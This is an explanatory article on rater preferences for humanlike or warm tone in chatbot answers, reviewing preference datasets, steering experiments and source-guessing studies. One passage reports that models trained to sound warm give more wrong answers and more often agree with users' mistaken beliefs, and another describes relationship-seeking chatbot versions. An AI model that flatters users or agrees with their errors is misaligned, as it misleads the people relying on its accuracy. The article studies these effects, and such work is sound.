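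Here s is the first 300 characters of the answer, and P is the average of 100 calculations. Suppose the "He said" and "She said" versions of a text have a combined probability of six in a million, and the "It said" version three in a million. The ratio is 2, and the score is its natural logarithm, 0.69. "Hello!" scores above zero because people say it far more often than things do, while a line of computer code scores below zero. Four students sorted sample texts by whether they seemed to come from a humanlike source, and the texts that did had reliably higher scores. The measure covers only tone, so a person who writes like an encyclopedia would score low.

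Cheng and colleagues applied it to five sets of preference data. Two come from people using chatbots: LMSys, from a public website where visitors compare models, and PRISM, from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The other three are for training models. In HH-RLHF, people chose between model answers. In Stanford Human Preferences, Reddit users voted on answers that other people wrote. In UltraFeedback, an AI did the rating, so that set isn't direct evidence of what people like.

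In all five sets, the preferred answers had a slightly less humanlike tone on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, where the preferred answers averaged about 0.04 and the rejected ones 0.08. (The paper prints these two scores in the opposite order, evidently by mistake.) Since the scores are logarithms, this gap means the ratio was about 4 percent lower for the preferred answers (e^−0.04 ≈ 0.96).

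The preferred answers were less humanlike in all ten topics that the researchers identified in LMSys, although the difference for mathematics could be due to chance. For greetings in PRISM, the preferred answers were 3 percent more humanlike. That difference could also be due to chance, but people would understandably prefer "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query."

Even a slight preference of this kind can change a model. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on 500 randomly chosen pairs of answers, and its tone became less humanlike. They trained another version, called DumT, only on pairs in which the preferred answer was the less humanlike one, and its tone changed more.

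### Why raters might prefer a less humanlike tone

The researchers had 492 participants compare answers from DumT and the original Llama on 500 questions where DumT's answer was clearly less humanlike. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided the winner. DumT won on 40 percent of the questions and the original on 36 percent, with no winner on the other 24 percent. DumT's win rate is 53 percent without ties, or 52 percent if each tie counts as half a win, and its lead could be due to chance.

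The participants' comments are more informative than the vote. Some liked DumT's answers because they left out pleasantries and got to the point. Others objected to an AI claiming feelings it doesn't have. One question came from a parent who had to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. The original model began by saying how sorry it was. One participant disliked this because an AI can't be sorry, but several preferred the original because it was friendlier. When the researchers instead told a model to sound less human, people disliked the answers and called them "robotic".

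The objection to false sympathy depends on knowing that an AI wrote the answer, since few people would complain if a friend said the same thing. Participants in this experiment knew that both answers came from AI, as people comparing chatbots generally do, so their choices reflect how they think a machine should talk. Those choices don't show that raters would mark down a person for sounding human. In the experiments with author labels, people found the same sympathetic message more empathic when they believed a person had written it.

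Tone also varies together with other qualities, such as usefulness and accuracy. In one LMSys example, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected answer begins with a cheerful promise to help, while the preferred one begins by listing ways to do it. In another, a user asks a model's age, and in the rejected answer the model says it is 30 years old. The more humanlike answers were less useful in the first case and false in the second, so raters had good reasons other than tone to reject them. Cheng and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and we don't know how often the same thing happened in the full data. One check would be to compare tone only in pairs where both answers were correct and equally complete.

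Length is another possible confounder. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), it carried more weight in people's ratings of AI answers than any other feature examined. At least 24 percent of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7 percent asked for a shorter or more concise one. HumT scores only the first 300 characters, but a model that opens with a pleasantry may also tend to write longer or shorter answers. Preferences also differ between groups of raters. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that raters favoured politer answers in two sets of preference data, including PRISM, but not in general data from a public chatbot arena.

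### When people like a warmer chatbot

An experiment that varied warmth within a single model found the opposite preference. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to acting eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

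After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. The warmer versions scored 7.4 points higher than the colder ones for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable, but only 0.2 points higher for being helpful, a difference that could be due to chance. Training a chatbot on such ratings would therefore reward warmth if people were asked which model they liked, but hardly at all if they were asked which was more helpful.

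This result is compatible with the small preference for a less humanlike tone. Cheng and colleagues compared single answers that often came from different models, so the friendlier answer could also be the less capable one. Kirk's participants had whole conversations, many on personal subjects, and never saw two versions side by side. They also liked moderate warmth best and found the most relationship-seeking version less appealing. Effects may also differ between countries, as *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found for engagement and trust.

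The warmer versions were rated 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train on first reactions, which overestimate how much people will like a warm model later. Yet participants with the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

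Chatbots have become warmer. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rose by almost a point a year. If raters prefer a less humanlike tone, developers may be setting the tone themselves instead of following raters' preferences. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

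That training can make a model worse at its task. Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the answers to be warmer while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on them. The models then answered questions on trivia, medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. On average, they gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than before the training. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, because the warm models were more inclined to agree. Three of the models had a second version trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations, and these did about as well as the originals or better. The extra errors therefore probably came from the warmth rather than from retraining in general.

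Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on rewritten answers rather than raters' choices, so their results don't show that preference data cause this damage. But raters who enjoy warmth and can't check the facts might well choose the worse answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse.

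### Choices and guesses about the source

In all these experiments, people knew the answers came from AI. *Too Good to Be Real?* compared human answers with AI answers, including some designed to seem more human. Some models saw a real answer before writing their own. In another version, the researchers cut passages that over-explained the reasoning and had a model fill the gaps more naturally. The table shows how often each kind of AI answer beat the human one. The paper mentions no ties.

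| AI answers | Judged more humanlike | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| Written after seeing a real answer | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Rewritten to explain less | 31.1% | 67.4% |

The answers that seemed more human were also slightly more popular, but with about 130 comparisons in each row, the seven-point rise in preference could be chance. People may also have preferred less explanation. All three kinds beat the human answers while seeming less human, so humanlikeness can't have mattered most.

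Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, released data on which texts annotators thought were human-written and which they preferred. The 19 annotators, all specialists in language technology, identified the source correctly 87.6 percent of the time across nine languages. The ten annotators who also gave preferences tended to prefer human text on material where they could recognise it, such as Chinese student essays. On material where they recognised it less well, such as Arabic tweets, they chose machine text at least two thirds of the time.

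Wang and colleagues suggest that people are biased towards human work when they recognise it, and otherwise lean towards machine text. The second claim is doubtful because annotators chose among one human text and two machine texts, or rejected all three, so someone who picked a text at random would choose a machine one two thirds of the time. The first claim could also be explained by the quality of the writing. The annotators found the machine-written essays shallow and badly connected, which would make them both easy to recognise and unpleasant to read.

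These data were not collected to train a chatbot. None of the preference sets described here that were collected for that purpose appears to record who raters thought had written each answer, and there was little reason to ask when both answers came from models. However, *ReMoDetect* (2024) found that an existing reward model, without further training, tended to score chatbots' texts higher than human ones. Raters' liking for machine style could explain this, but so could the chatbots' own training, since developers had already trained them to score well on similar reward models.

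Developers could test whether raters' guesses about who wrote an answer affect their preferences. They could add some human answers to their ordinary comparisons and, after each choice, ask a random half of the raters who they thought had written each answer. If raters preferred machine answers even when they guessed the source wrong, the reward model would be learning from the text and not from those guesses.
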